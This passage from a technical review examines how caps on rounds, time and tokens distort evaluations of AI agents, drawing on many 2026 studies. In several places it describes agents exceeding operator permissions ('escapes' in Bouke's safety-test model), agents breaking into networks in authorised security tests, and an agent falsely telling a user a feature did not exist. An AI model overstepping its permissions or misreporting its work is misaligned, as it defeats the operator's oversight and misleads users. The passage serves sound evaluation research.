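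Only one of the five systems, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, has a second cap, because Amazon's service ends a session at its own limit, whatever the state of the task. A fair comparison of conversation lengths would use the shortest limit that applied to any system for all five.

### A few loops can dominate the token count

Long runs distort token counts more than round counts, because the input grows with the square of the number of rounds, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also notes. If every round again adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, the 100 runs in the example, with capped runs counted, give these figures:

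| | Cap of 100 | Cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rounds | 30 | 35 |
| Mean tokens | 1.39 million | 2.90 million |
| Median tokens | 0.42 million | 0.42 million |
| Share of all tokens used by the five runaway runs | 36% | 69% |

Doubling the cap adds only five rounds to the mean length, but it doubles the mean token count without solving a single additional task.

Token use in real runs is similarly skewed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the mean exceeded the median in 89 of 90 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For a Qwen model in a harness called Pi, the 5% of software-task runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of all tokens, and nearly all the tokens went to failed attempts.

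In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) examined how small faults in an agent's input affect its work. They made twelve altered versions of each office and tool-use task, for example by removing a fact from the user's request or describing a tool incorrectly. They then compared the lengths of the altered and original runs as a ratio, where 1 means equal length.

The typical run hardly changed. Across all kinds of alteration, the median ratios for tool calls, rounds, input tokens and output tokens were between 0.82 and 1.11. When the alteration introduced incorrect information, the median ratio for input tokens was 0.92, but the mean was close to 2, with a standard deviation of almost 6. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to a few runs that resembled loops.

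Two or three runs could be enough to cause this. The incorrect-information group had 93 pairs of runs. If the ratio of input tokens was 1 in 90 or 91 pairs and almost 40 in the other two or three, the mean would be about 2 and the standard deviation about 6. Normal variation is much smaller. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), when the same agent attempted the same coding problem several times, the run with the most tokens generally used about twice as many as the run with the fewest.

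On its own, the mean would suggest that incorrect information doubles the work of a typical run, and the median would suggest that it adds none. Xu and colleagues mainly report the median and the middle half of the ratios, and treat the mean as a sign of problems in the tail.

Some runs that used many tokens still succeeded. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, the alterations raised the mean token use of successful runs by 73% but barely changed the median. In one run, the agent had wrong information about its tools and guessed at the call format until a call worked, at step 6 instead of step 2. Removing failed or capped runs from the data would therefore leave part of the tail.

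Task selection may also have hidden part of the tail. Xu and colleagues report results for 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tool-use tasks, those on which the original and all twelve altered versions were completed within their computing budget. If tasks with very long runs were less likely to be completed, this selection works like exclusion, but removes whole tasks instead of single runs.

### Summaries that withstand a long tail

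The success rate over all runs, at a stated cap, is the measure least affected by runaway runs. Each run counts once, so a loop of 10,000 rounds affects the rate no more than a wrong answer in round 5. In the example, the rate rises only from 60% to 63% when the cap doubles from 50 to 100.

The median and other percentiles are also unaffected by the cap if few enough runs hit it. The 90th percentile doesn't change as long as fewer than 10% of runs are capped, which is why JAM's figure of 14 rounds on HotpotQA would be the same with a higher cap. If 12% had hit the cap, the 90th percentile would have been 20, the cap itself. The median doesn't change as long as fewer than 50% of runs are capped. On WebShop, 47% of the analysed runs hit the cap, so the median is still unaffected but falls among the longest finished runs.

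Because the median is stable, it can hide a serious looping problem. In the 100-run example, the median would still be 20 rounds if another 29 of the short runs turned into runaways. Evaluations should therefore report the share of capped runs alongside the median.

The restricted mean reflects loops and is always finite, but it becomes less precise as the cap rises. If the evaluator repeated the example with 100 new runs, the number of runaways would vary by chance. With a cap of 100, the mean of 30 rounds has a standard error of about 2. With a cap of 1,000, the mean is 75 and the standard error is about 21, because a handful of runs determines most of the result. A ten-round difference between two agents would be meaningful with a cap of 100 but could easily be noise with a cap of 1,000.

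Averaging ratios is a poor choice even without loops. If one run takes twice as long as its counterpart and another takes half as long, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.25, which looks like an increase where there is none. The median ratio avoids most of this distortion.

Budgeting, however, requires the mean, because the operator pays for every token, including those spent in loops. In the *AgentPerturb* experiment with Hunyuan-3-High, successes per million tokens fell by 44% while the median cost of a success stayed almost the same. An operator who budgeted from the median would have run out of money with little more than half the expected work done.

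## How studies treat capped runs, and what excluding them changes

When a transcript fills the context window, a harness can shorten it, which developers call *compaction*. Users complain that agents sometimes abandon a sound plan afterwards. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) compared three ways of compacting the same session. Nine of their 105 runs hit a time cap, and the paper describes these runs in enough detail to work out how much the result depends on how they are counted.

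### A cap meant for runaway sessions

The session came from Pi, an open-source coding harness. A user had found that text copied from Pi with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that it could intercept Pi's copy function and clean the text there. Before it wrote any code for this, compaction removed the reasoning that contained the decision. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that Pi offered no way to intercept the copy.

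Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and restarted it 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Pi's default method has the model write a summary. Two add-ons, pi-vcc and Woolford's transparent-compact-pi (TC), shorten the transcript by fixed rules and let the agent look up what they removed. A run counted as a success if the agent had committed code (saved it to the project's history) that intercepted Pi's copy function as planned. TC succeeded in 24 of 35 runs, the default in 13 and pi-vcc in 12. With compaction switched off, the agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs.

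Woolford and Suzuki capped runs at 90 minutes to avoid wasting time on runaway sessions. This was about twice the length of a typical run, as the median times for the three methods were between 35 and 46 minutes. The cap stopped three runs with TC, four with pi-vcc and two with the default. Under their preregistered plan, the researchers scored these runs on whatever the agent had committed by then.

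Most of the nine were probably not runaway runs. Two of the TC runs had committed the planned fix and were still working when time ran out. Five others had committed nothing, but Woolford and Suzuki judged from the agent's reasoning that they were on the way to the fix. The remaining two, both with pi-vcc, may have been making no progress.

The scoring rule also favors agents that commit early, because a capped run gets credit only if the agent committed a fix before the cap, even if it was still polishing that fix. By chance this helped TC: two of its three capped runs received credit, while none of the other methods' six capped runs did.

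The runs without compaction needed a slower setup, so Woolford and Suzuki raised their cap to 155 minutes. The longest of these runs took 117 minutes, and the original cap would have stopped it.

### How far nine runs could move the result

The table shows how the two main comparisons change with the treatment of capped runs. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if TC were no better than the other method, and the registered threshold was 0.05. Woolford and Suzuki report the first three rows. The last two are rough calculations from their counts, using a normal approximation that gives slightly lower p-values than their exact test.

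| Treatment of the nine capped runs | TC | pi-vcc | Default | p, TC vs pi-vcc | p, TC vs default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the committed code | 24/35 | 12/35 | 13/35 | 0.0028 | 0.0052 |
| Count all nine as failures | 22/35 | 12/35 | 13/35 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Count the seven promising runs as successes | 25/35 | 14/35 | 15/35 | 0.0045 | 0.0087 |
| Exclude all nine | 22/32 | 12/31 | 13/33 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
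| Assume the worst for TC | 22/35 | 16/35 | 15/35 | about 0.08 | about 0.05 |

Excluding the capped runs would have left TC's success rate at 69% and raised pi-vcc's from 34% to 39%, narrowing TC's lead from about 35 percentage points to about 30.

The published conclusion holds under any reasonable treatment of the capped runs. It fails in the worst case, which denies TC credit for its two committed fixes and counts every capped run with the other methods as a success. The comparison with pi-vcc would then have missed the threshold, and the second comparison would never have taken place, because the plan allowed the researchers to collect the 35 default runs only if TC beat pi-vcc first. But this case requires discarding two working fixes and crediting two runs that showed no sign of reaching one.

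TC's lead over pi-vcc is safe because it was large and few runs hit the cap. Seven of the 70 runs were capped, three for one agent and four for the other. However those seven would have ended, TC's lead must be between 6 and 13 runs out of 35, or between 17 and 37 percentage points. The 20-point width of this range is the sum of the two capped shares (3/35 and 4/35), so readers can calculate it for any paper that reports how many of each agent's runs were capped. If TC had led by only 15 points with the same pattern of capped runs, the worst case would have put it slightly behind.

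A follow-up experiment came closer to that situation. Woolford and Suzuki removed TC's notes to the agent about what it has lost, and the number of successes fell from 24 to 20. Three runs with the notes and two without them were capped, so the true difference could be anything from zero to five runs. They did not detect a difference, and would not have detected one however they treated the capped runs.

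### Leaving unfinished runs without a score

Far more runs ended at the limit in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026). The agents had to find a published specialist model, such as one that predicts how RNA molecules fold, and write code to run it on new data. The researchers varied the agent's instructions, model and time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), among other things, and ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. They limited minutes rather than rounds because steps vary in length: one might read a file and another might retrain a specialist model.

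Of the 8,640 runs, 19.3% ran out of time before the agent submitted anything. These runs received no score. The main measure is the share of the gap between the language model and the specialist that the agent closed:

*G* = (agent's score − language model's score) / (specialist's score − language model's score).

A *G* of 0 means the agent did no better than the language model alone, and a *G* of 1 means it matched the specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues average *G* over finished runs only and report the completion rate beside it. This is defensible for this kind of score because a missing file of predictions has no natural value. On the galaxy task, the underlying score can be negative, so giving unfinished runs a zero would rank them above many finished ones.

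Still, a user whose agent returns nothing can fall back on the language model's own answer, which corresponds to *G* = 0. Giving unfinished runs that value changes the results, as shown in the last column, which is the product of the two before it.

| Task | Runs finished | *G*, finished runs | *G*, unfinished runs as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 0.854 | 0.53 |
| Classifying DNA sequences | 89.3% | 0.844 | 0.75 |
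| Distances of galaxies | 76.3% | 0.750 | 0.57 |

Agents look best on RNA folding if unfinished runs are excluded and worst if they count as zero. (On the fourth task the specialist was worse than the language model, so *G* is not defined.)

Excluding unfinished runs also makes it harder to tell whether more time helps. For the smallest model, raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes increased the number of finished runs but lowered their average *G* by 0.067. The agent may have used the extra minutes to pursue a bad approach further, or the average may have fallen only because weak runs that were previously excluded now finished and counted.

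Wiedmann and colleagues tested this by comparing only configurations that had finished runs at every time limit. The drop shrank to 0.045. When they required at least three finished runs out of five at each limit, it disappeared, with averages of 0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20. They conclude that part of the drop came from selection. The largest model improved with more time, by 0.036 in the matched comparison and 0.025 in the raw one.

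Matching also has a drawback, because it discards the configurations that finish least often. On RNA folding, 6.7% of configurations never finished a run, so they have no average to compare. Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished only some of their five runs, so a study that ran each configuration once would also have excluded many of them by chance.

### When the limit is part of the task

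Counting capped runs as failures makes most sense if the agent will face the same limit in use. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an evaluation kit for a competition in which agents repair reported bugs. The kit counts a run that ends at a limit as not solved, just like a run that ends without a patch. In the competition, an agent has 12 hours for all its tasks and works through them one after another. A slow agent runs out of time for the last tasks, so the score partly measures speed.

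The same time limit constrains slower models more than faster ones. On the competition's hardware, the larger of the two models Nguyen tested writes about 35 tokens a second, so it can write at most about 17,000 tokens in eight minutes. The smaller model writes 2.8 times as fast and rarely runs out of time. When Nguyen tested the larger model on a faster machine, the software slowed every response to the speed expected on the competition's hardware. Otherwise, a run might have finished in testing but been cut off in the competition.

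In Nguyen's study, three changes to the smaller agent looked promising at first, but on new tasks the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points, and none passed the test fixed in advance. With differences this small, a few extra capped runs on one side can create or hide a gain. Recomputing such a result with the time-limited runs treated as missing would show whether the conclusion depends on them.

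### Separating stuck runs from interrupted ones

A more ambitious rule treats capped runs differently depending on what the agent was doing when it stopped. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It records a *stall* when a run ends without success after a sustained period in which the agent finds nothing new and tries nothing meaningfully different. Changing only a username, a path or a command option doesn't count as different. This definition is close to that of a semantic loop. A person reads the end of the transcript to decide whether the run stalled.

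Lovelace and colleagues count stalls as failures but exclude runs aborted by an outside fault, such as a crashed target or a lost network connection. They also exclude runs that ran out of budget while the agent was still making progress, on the grounds that such an interruption is not evidence about the agent's reasoning.

An older system using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 stalled in all three of its runs on the two harder machines, after completing between seven and nine of 14 subtasks. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password, but mistook the decoy text inside it for the password and spent about ten cycles guessing at logins. Leaving out the runs in the stall category would have hidden both these failures and the partial progress.

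A newer system using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in every run that met the inclusion criteria. This result is harder to interpret because the criteria exclude runs in which the agent was still making slow progress when its budget ran out, even if it would eventually have failed.

Three exploratory runs on a longer target show how difficult the judgement can be. Claude Opus 5 used up a cap of 60 decisions in each run without ever gaining access. It never repeated a task with the same objective, but it returned to the same two exposed services 20 to 25 times per run, each time after recording some new piece of evidence. Strictly speaking, an agent that keeps finding new evidence has not stalled, and the exclusion rule would remove all three runs as still in progress. Lovelace and colleagues nevertheless describe them as stalled, and that seems right, since two of the runs never even attempted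 an exploit. Depending on the reading, the result on this target is three failures out of three or no data at all. (Lovelace and colleagues kept these runs out of the main comparison for other reasons, including the different model.)

### The same failure under two names

A cap can also change what kind of failure a study reports. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching a memory of past conversations. It scored each run against a budget of two memory calls, but the harness did not enforce this budget, so an agent could exceed it and still answer. A separate limit capped the number of steps in a run.

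With a low step limit, Qwen3-8B never made more than two memory calls, and it answered 61.52% of the questions correctly and 38.48% incorrectly. Shao and colleagues then repeated the 4,485 runs (out of 10,000) that had made exactly two calls, this time with a limit of six steps. The table covers all 10,000 runs before and after this change. The paper reports that 37.65% of runs went over budget after the change, and the shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from its other figures.

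| Outcome | Low step limit | After the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Right, within two calls | 61.52% | 52.80% |
| Right, over budget | 0% | 10.43% |
| Wrong, within two calls | 38.48% | 9.55% |
| Wrong, over budget | 0% | 27.22% |

Under the higher limit, the agent's overall success rose by just 1.71 points, as failures fell from 38.48% to 36.77% of questions. Most of the failures had moved from "wrong answers" to "over budget", so a report that listed only those two categories would suggest a transformed agent, with wrong answers down by three quarters. Failures that looked like poor reading of the evidence under the low limit looked like endless searching under the higher one. Someone who used the low-limit figures to decide what to fix would probably have worked on the wrong problem.

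In the first row, the agent answered 61.52% of the questions correctly within two calls when the low limit forced it to stop, but only 52.80% within two calls when it was free to continue, because it often kept searching instead of answering. Evaluators sometimes take long runs and calculate afterwards how many would have met a tighter budget. For this agent, that calculation would have underestimated performance under a real cap by almost nine percentage points.

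Which memory system scores higher also depends on whether there is a limit on calls. With the largest history that Shao and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B answered 63.10% of questions correctly using LiCoMemory and 58.15% using HippoRAG. If answers that took more than two calls count as failures, LiCoMemory drops to 52.20% and HippoRAG stays at 58.15%. LiCoMemory is therefore the better choice only if the user can wait for the extra calls.

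### How often evaluations merge the two

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 agent safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 79 (77%) did not separate running out of budget from failing. Only 26 had a separate outcome for agents that stopped safely, such as by declaring a task impossible or handing it to a person. These evaluations mostly test whether agents overstep their permissions, so the 77% figure can't be applied to coding benchmarks.

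In a safety test, the merger can make a risky agent look harmless. Bouke describes a run as a series of attempts, each of which may end it in success, in a safe stop or in an *escape*, an action with effects outside what the operator allowed. If the chance of an escape is *e* on every attempt and the chance of any ending is *h*, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

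In one of Bouke's examples, each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of an escape, so *h* = 0.02. With a cap of ten attempts, 9.2% of runs end in an escape, 9.2% succeed, and about 82% hit the cap. Counting those capped runs as task failures will make the agent appear to overstep rarely. Without a cap, half of all runs would eventually end in an escape.

Excluding the capped runs happens to give the right long-run answer here, since half of the finished runs are escapes. This is the best theoretical argument for exclusion, but it depends on the mix of endings staying the same from the first attempt to the last. The mix would change if an agent acted more recklessly as its legitimate options ran out, or if the easy tasks finished early. The quick successes and long failures on SWE-bench suggest that debugging runs usually have the second problem.

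### When leaving runs out is justified

The practical case for excluding a run is that when the evaluator's own equipment breaks, the result doesn't measure the agent's performance. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) leaves out runs whose grading was inconclusive, and the effect is negligible. Its assistant, Fo, completed 220 of 309 graded errands, or 71.2%. Three runs of each of the 104 errands should have given 312 results. If the three missing runs had all failed, the rate would be 70.5%, and if they had all succeeded, 71.5%. The study does count a run as failed if the assistant gives up too early, because the assistant caused that outcome.

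Runs that hit a fault can be excluded without biasing the results only if the fault is as likely to hit a run that is going well as one that is going badly. A full disk or exhausted memory may look like an infrastructure fault when a looping agent caused it. Lovelace and colleagues list a provider's usage limit among their reasons for exclusion, but such limits mainly affect long runs. On their longest target, a single run outlasted the provider's usage window, so excluding every run that hit the limit would have removed exactly the runs in which the agent made no progress.

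Lovelace and colleagues avoided this by saving the state of each run and resuming it when the next window opened. Resuming or repeating an interrupted run is generally better than dropping it, but it can disturb the run. When one target crashed, the researchers continued on a fresh copy, and the rollback deleted an exploitation task the agent had already selected. If a fault comes from the harness, as with the agent in *Bounded Loops* that had no permission to write files, the evaluator should fix it and rerun every affected task.

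Excluding capped runs is also right when the question is only about finished work. A developer who reviews every patch an agent submits wants to know how often a submitted patch is correct, and capped runs that produced no patch are irrelevant to that. By that measure, the small model in the SWE-smith experiment nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same comparison would mislead someone choosing between the two models, because the small one solved far fewer issues overall.

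## Terminal-Bench: what happens when the time limit is raised

An evaluator has to raise the limit to find out what capped runs would have done with more time, because no way of counting those runs can show it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarks as Software*, giving agents up to 32 times the normal time on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that each have their own time limit.

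Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling a C compiler, training a text classifier or cracking the password of a compressed archive. Each task includes a written instruction, an isolated computer with the necessary files, a reference solution known to be correct, tests that grade the result, and limits on time, memory and processors. The agent works until it finishes or runs out of time, and the harness then runs the tests on what the agent left behind.

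Task contributors set the limits based on what they had needed themselves, and some limits were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark, found various kinds of defects in 28 tasks and released a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Only four of the repairs changed a time limit. The repair to the archive password task changed only the time and memory limits, and the task's average success rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%.

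### How the failed runs ended

Even on the repaired benchmark, over half of failed runs timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. These harnesses ran different models, so the difference may come as much from the models as from the harnesses.

These figures also don't show how often runs timed out. If 7 of an agent's 100 runs time out and 3 end in a wrong answer, timeouts make up 70% of its failures. For an agent with 9 timeouts and 41 wrong answers in 100 runs, the share is only 18%, although it timed out more often.

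The weakest agents did struggle with the time limit. In Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness, timeouts were the main type of failure for GPT 5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6 and two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B. This breakdown excludes the roughly 27% of runs that ended in an infrastructure fault, such as a crashed sandbox or an interrupted connection to the model. If such faults hit long runs more often than short ones, timeouts would have been more common without them.

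Of the timed-out runs with test results, 11.8% passed, which means the agent had produced a working solution but had not yet stopped. At that rate, grading timed-out runs instead of counting them all as failures adds about three successes for every 25 timeouts.

### Slow runs and stuck runs

The remaining timeouts are harder to interpret, because a slow agent and a stuck agent can get the same results under a short limit. For example, if each attempts 100 tasks with 15 minutes per task, both might solve 50, give a wrong answer on 20 and run out of time on 30. With eight hours per task, the slow agent might solve 24 of those 30, raising its score to 74%, while the stuck agent would keep looping and still score 50%.

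The largest increase that Buchanan and colleagues tested was 32-fold, which turns a 15-minute limit into eight hours. Most runs did not need all the extra time, because an agent could stop when it finished, but the cost still restricted the test to some of the agents. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those with the small Qwen 3.5 models, so most of the other agents' remaining failures had causes other than the limit.

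Raising the time limit removed most of the gap between two harnesses. Buchanan and colleagues ran the same OpenAI models, with the same reasoning setting, in Terminus-2 and in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. At the normal limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, a gap as large as many differences between models. With 32 times the limit, that gap closed, and for GPT 5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. This suggests that, given enough time, the models can solve nearly as many problems in Terminus-2 as in Codex.

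Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed, which helps a user with a deadline but is weak evidence of which tasks the model can eventually solve. At the normal time limit, being too slow to finish a task lowers the score in the same way as being unable to solve it.

Buchanan and colleagues measured *coverage*, an estimate of the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds. For the small open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B), coverage rose with the time limit but flattened at a lower level than for the stronger models. Some of the small models' timed-out runs would have succeeded with more time, but many others would not have succeeded with any of the limits tested.

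A flat curve can mean that runs end with wrong answers or that they don't end at all. The Qwen models still had runs in progress at 32 times the normal limit, and these are the closest thing in the experiment to runaway runs. Only the logs could show whether those agents were looping or still trying new ideas, because a time sweep doesn't capture what agents do during a run.

More time also doesn't help when a task is faulty, for example because its tests reject correct solutions. GLM 5.1, running in Claude Code, solved eight more tasks on the repaired benchmark than on the original and overtook GPT 5.4, whose coverage barely changed. GLM 5.1 also reached high coverage in much less time than the other agents. UK AISI has similarly raised token budgets, including on Terminal-Bench, but delays that use no tokens, such as a slow build, also count toward a time limit.

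### Setting a limit from a known solution

Running every evaluation at 32 times the normal limit would be expensive, so a benchmark needs a cheaper way to choose its limits. Buchanan and colleagues start from the reference solution. When they raised a time limit that was too tight, they stayed close to the contributor's original figure but allowed at least 1.5 times as long as the reference solution and the tests had needed. They applied the same rule to memory and processor limits.

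The slack prevents a correct solution from failing because a computer ran slowly. Keeping the limit near the original figure preserves the difficulty the contributor intended. Buchanan and colleagues decided against tuning each limit separately because that would require repeated sweeps and add another subjective choice. Anyone can check a limit based on the reference solution by running that solution.

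The rule's minimum of 1.5 times the reference solution's run time may be too short for an agent, because the reference solution already contains the answer. If the solution takes 12 minutes to run, the limit must be at least 18 minutes, but an agent that spends seven minutes reading files before starting the same computation would need 19. If the solution runs in two seconds, the minimum is only three seconds, so the agent's time to think depends entirely on the contributor's original estimate.

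Buchanan and colleagues therefore call their rule a *feasibility floor*. It ensures that a correct solution can finish, but not that an agent has a fair chance of finding one. They recommend also testing how much the results change with the time limit, rather than fitting the limit to a particular set of agents.

### Twenty minutes and five hours

A much smaller increase was enough in *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether coding agents still meet the same requirements when a user revises them several times instead of stating them all at once. Fourteen combinations of model and harness worked on five tasks from real software projects. Each run had a 20-minute limit, and a timeout counted as a failure.

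Wu and colleagues then repeated 41 timed-out runs with a limit of 40 minutes, and all 41 finished. Nine could not be scored because their records failed a validity check. Of the remaining 32 runs, 26 (81%) succeeded. This is slightly above the 78% success rate in the main experiment, so the runs that originally timed out were probably not bound to fail. Even if all nine unscored runs had failed, the success rate across the 41 would be 63%.

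But these runs started from scratch, so some of the 41 might have finished within 20 minutes on a second try. Wu and colleagues did not repeat them at the original limit, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the extra time. Partly for this reason, they left the repeats out of their main results. Even if all 26 successes had replaced failures, the overall success rate would have risen only from 77.7% to 79.9%.

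A second cap may have influenced which runs timed out. One of the two harnesses, mini-swe-agent, also stopped a run once it had cost $0.25. An agent looping at full speed would probably have spent that much in under 20 minutes, so the runs that reached the time limit would mostly have been slow ones. All ten scored repeats with mini-swe-agent succeeded, compared with 16 of 22 with OpenHands, which had no cost limit. These results fit the explanation, but there are too few repeats to confirm it.

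Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) set a much longer limit of five hours per run for their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Agents work on a remote computer, and their tasks come from projects that professionals had completed in their own work, such as comparing two doctors' readings of chest X-rays or animating a character. Only 3.8% of runs timed out. The share varied from about 1% with lightweight harnesses to 5.7% with a harness called OpenClaw.

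If every timed-out run had succeeded, the average success rate would have risen by at most 3.8 points. The best system solved only 24.0% of the tasks, so nearly all failures must have causes other than the time limit. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and traced about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

Even a small share of timeouts can affect a comparison between two systems with similar scores. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 24.0% of the tasks and OpenClaw solved 21.1%. The 2.9-point gap is smaller than OpenClaw's timeout rate, although that rate covers all the models run in OpenClaw. A longer limit could close the gap if many of the GPT-5.5 runs that timed out in OpenClaw were on track to solve the task.

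### When extra rounds change little

Tests that raise a cap on rounds have produced much smaller gains. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which a planning agent hands parts of a task to other agents for searching, browsing and analysis. The planner was capped at 20 rounds, and the other agents at three or five per assignment. The system solved 32.73% of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research and other tools. Its agents reached a round cap 255 times, which can exceed the number of questions because a single question can involve many assignments.

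Pei and colleagues then allowed 50% more rounds. The success rate on GAIA rose to 33.13%, and the agents still reached a cap 250 times. On DeepSearch, another test of web research, the success rate stayed at 14%.

The gain on GAIA, from 32.73% to 33.13%, amounts to less than one question and may not be real. The first score corresponds to 54 correct answers out of 165, and the second is what 54 out of 163 would give. The system may therefore have solved the same number of questions both times, with two questions missing from the second total.

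More rounds probably didn't help because agents that were stuck mostly used them for more retries. In the logs, agents often repeated a failed call with the same arguments until they reached the cap. In 70 cases, an agent called a tool by the wrong name even though the error message listed the valid names. In more than 180 cases, an agent used up its attempts on a website that had blocked it instead of trying another source.

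Changing the agents' instructions had a larger effect. SCOPE, the paper's method, uses a language model to write short guidelines based on what went wrong or took too long earlier. With these guidelines in the agents' system prompt, the success rate on GAIA rose to 46.06%. The total number of rounds fell from 9,824 to 7,430, although the agents still reached a cap 227 times.

With the guidelines in the user's message instead, the agents reached a cap only 130 times but solved just 41.21% of the questions. Pei and colleagues suspect that these agents followed the guidelines too strictly and stopped too early. Fewer capped runs therefore don't necessarily mean a better agent.

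In *WorldBench*, Ranaldi and colleagues varied the cap more widely, rerunning their office tasks with caps between 10 and 50 rounds. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and left all unrelated files unchanged. The table shows four models' success rates and the share of runs that reached the main experiment's cap of 30 rounds.

| Model | Cap of 10 | Cap of 20 | Cap of 30 | Cap of 50 | Capped at 30 |
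|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 49.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 39.5% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% | 21.0% | 24.1% | 26.0% | 34% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 5.2% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 11.9% | 58% |

Success rates rose steeply up to a cap of 20 rounds and hardly at all after 30. For EuroLLM-9B, 58% of runs reached the cap of 30, but allowing another 20 rounds produced only about one more success per 100 runs. This means that about 2% of the runs that reached the cap succeeded when given the extra rounds. The same calculation gives about 6% for Llama 3.3 70B. In SpecPath, by contrast, at least 63% of the repeated runs succeeded.

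Ranaldi and colleagues report that the agents spent the additional rounds on repeated inspections and unproductive edits. The harness flagged an agent as stuck and ended the run after five identical actions in a row, so few of these runs can have been exact loops, and those that reached the cap must have varied their actions at least a little.

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2026) provides weaker evidence from a different kind of task. Agents used 3D modelling software to recreate scenes from images or video, with caps of 30 to 80 rounds depending on the task. Across eleven systems, those that used a larger share of their allowed rounds tended to score lower (correlation −0.68). Weak systems may simply need more rounds, and because the comparison is between different systems under the same caps, it can't show how any one of them would score under a higher cap.

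The figures suggest that a lower cap could change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.9 out of 100 and used 82.9% of its allowed rounds on average, while GPT 5.4, at a medium reasoning setting, scored 48.7 and used 32.8%. With the five tasks weighted equally, an average of 82.9% means that at least about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's runs used more than half of their allowed rounds. Halving the caps would have cut those runs short, but an average GPT 5.4 run would still have fit. Claude Opus 4.6 could then have fallen behind, unless its later rounds contributed little.

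### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that a time limit counts delays, while a round cap counts only rounds. An agent on Terminal-Bench can time out after a few rounds that were all productive, but an agent that reaches a round cap has had all its chances to act. Time limits therefore tend to stop more slow runs, and round caps are more likely to stop stuck ones.

The room left by the original limit also explains part of the difference. The reference solutions in *WorldBench* take 3.3 actions on average, not counting switches between applications, so a cap of 30 allows about nine times as many. On Terminal-Bench, the repair rule guarantees only 1.5 times as long as the reference solution needs. Raising a tight cap helped in *WorldBench* too. Doubling it from 10 rounds to 20 raised GPT-4o's success rate by 8.9 points, but by round 30 most agents that could finish a task had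 done so.

The effect of a longer limit also depends on the agent. On Terminal-Bench, GPT 5.4 in the slower harness caught up when it had more time, while the small Qwen models levelled off with the same increase. An agent that keeps making the same mistake, like those in the SCOPE experiment, gains little from a longer limit, whatever unit the limit is measured in.

The increases also differed greatly in size. Pei and colleagues raised their caps by half, and Ranaldi and colleagues went from 30 rounds to 50, whereas Buchanan and colleagues multiplied the time by 32. The tests with round caps therefore can't rule out that a much larger increase would rescue more runs. The SCOPE experiment showed little sign of this, since raising the caps by half reduced the number of times agents reached a cap by only 2%.

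An evaluator can find out which situation applies by repeating a sample of capped runs, once at the original limit and once at double. Wu and colleagues repeated 41 of 1,470 runs, but their test lacked this comparison. If many more runs succeed at the double limit, the original limit was largely measuring speed. If about as many succeed at both limits, doubling mainly makes the failures more expensive.

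## Government tests of agents with larger token budgets

A limit that is too tight makes an agent look weaker than it is on a coding benchmark, and it can make a dangerous capability look absent in a safety test. Governments test whether agents can break into computer networks to learn what defenders will soon face, and attackers aren't bound by the evaluator's cap.

UK AISI, the government institute that developed Inspect, built a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, the institute would have recorded no completed attacks, even by models that could complete one with a larger budget.

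### Seven benchmarks and budgets of up to 100 million tokens

A team at UK AISI measured how much such limits matter across different kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, HealthBench tests answers to medical questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge in many fields.

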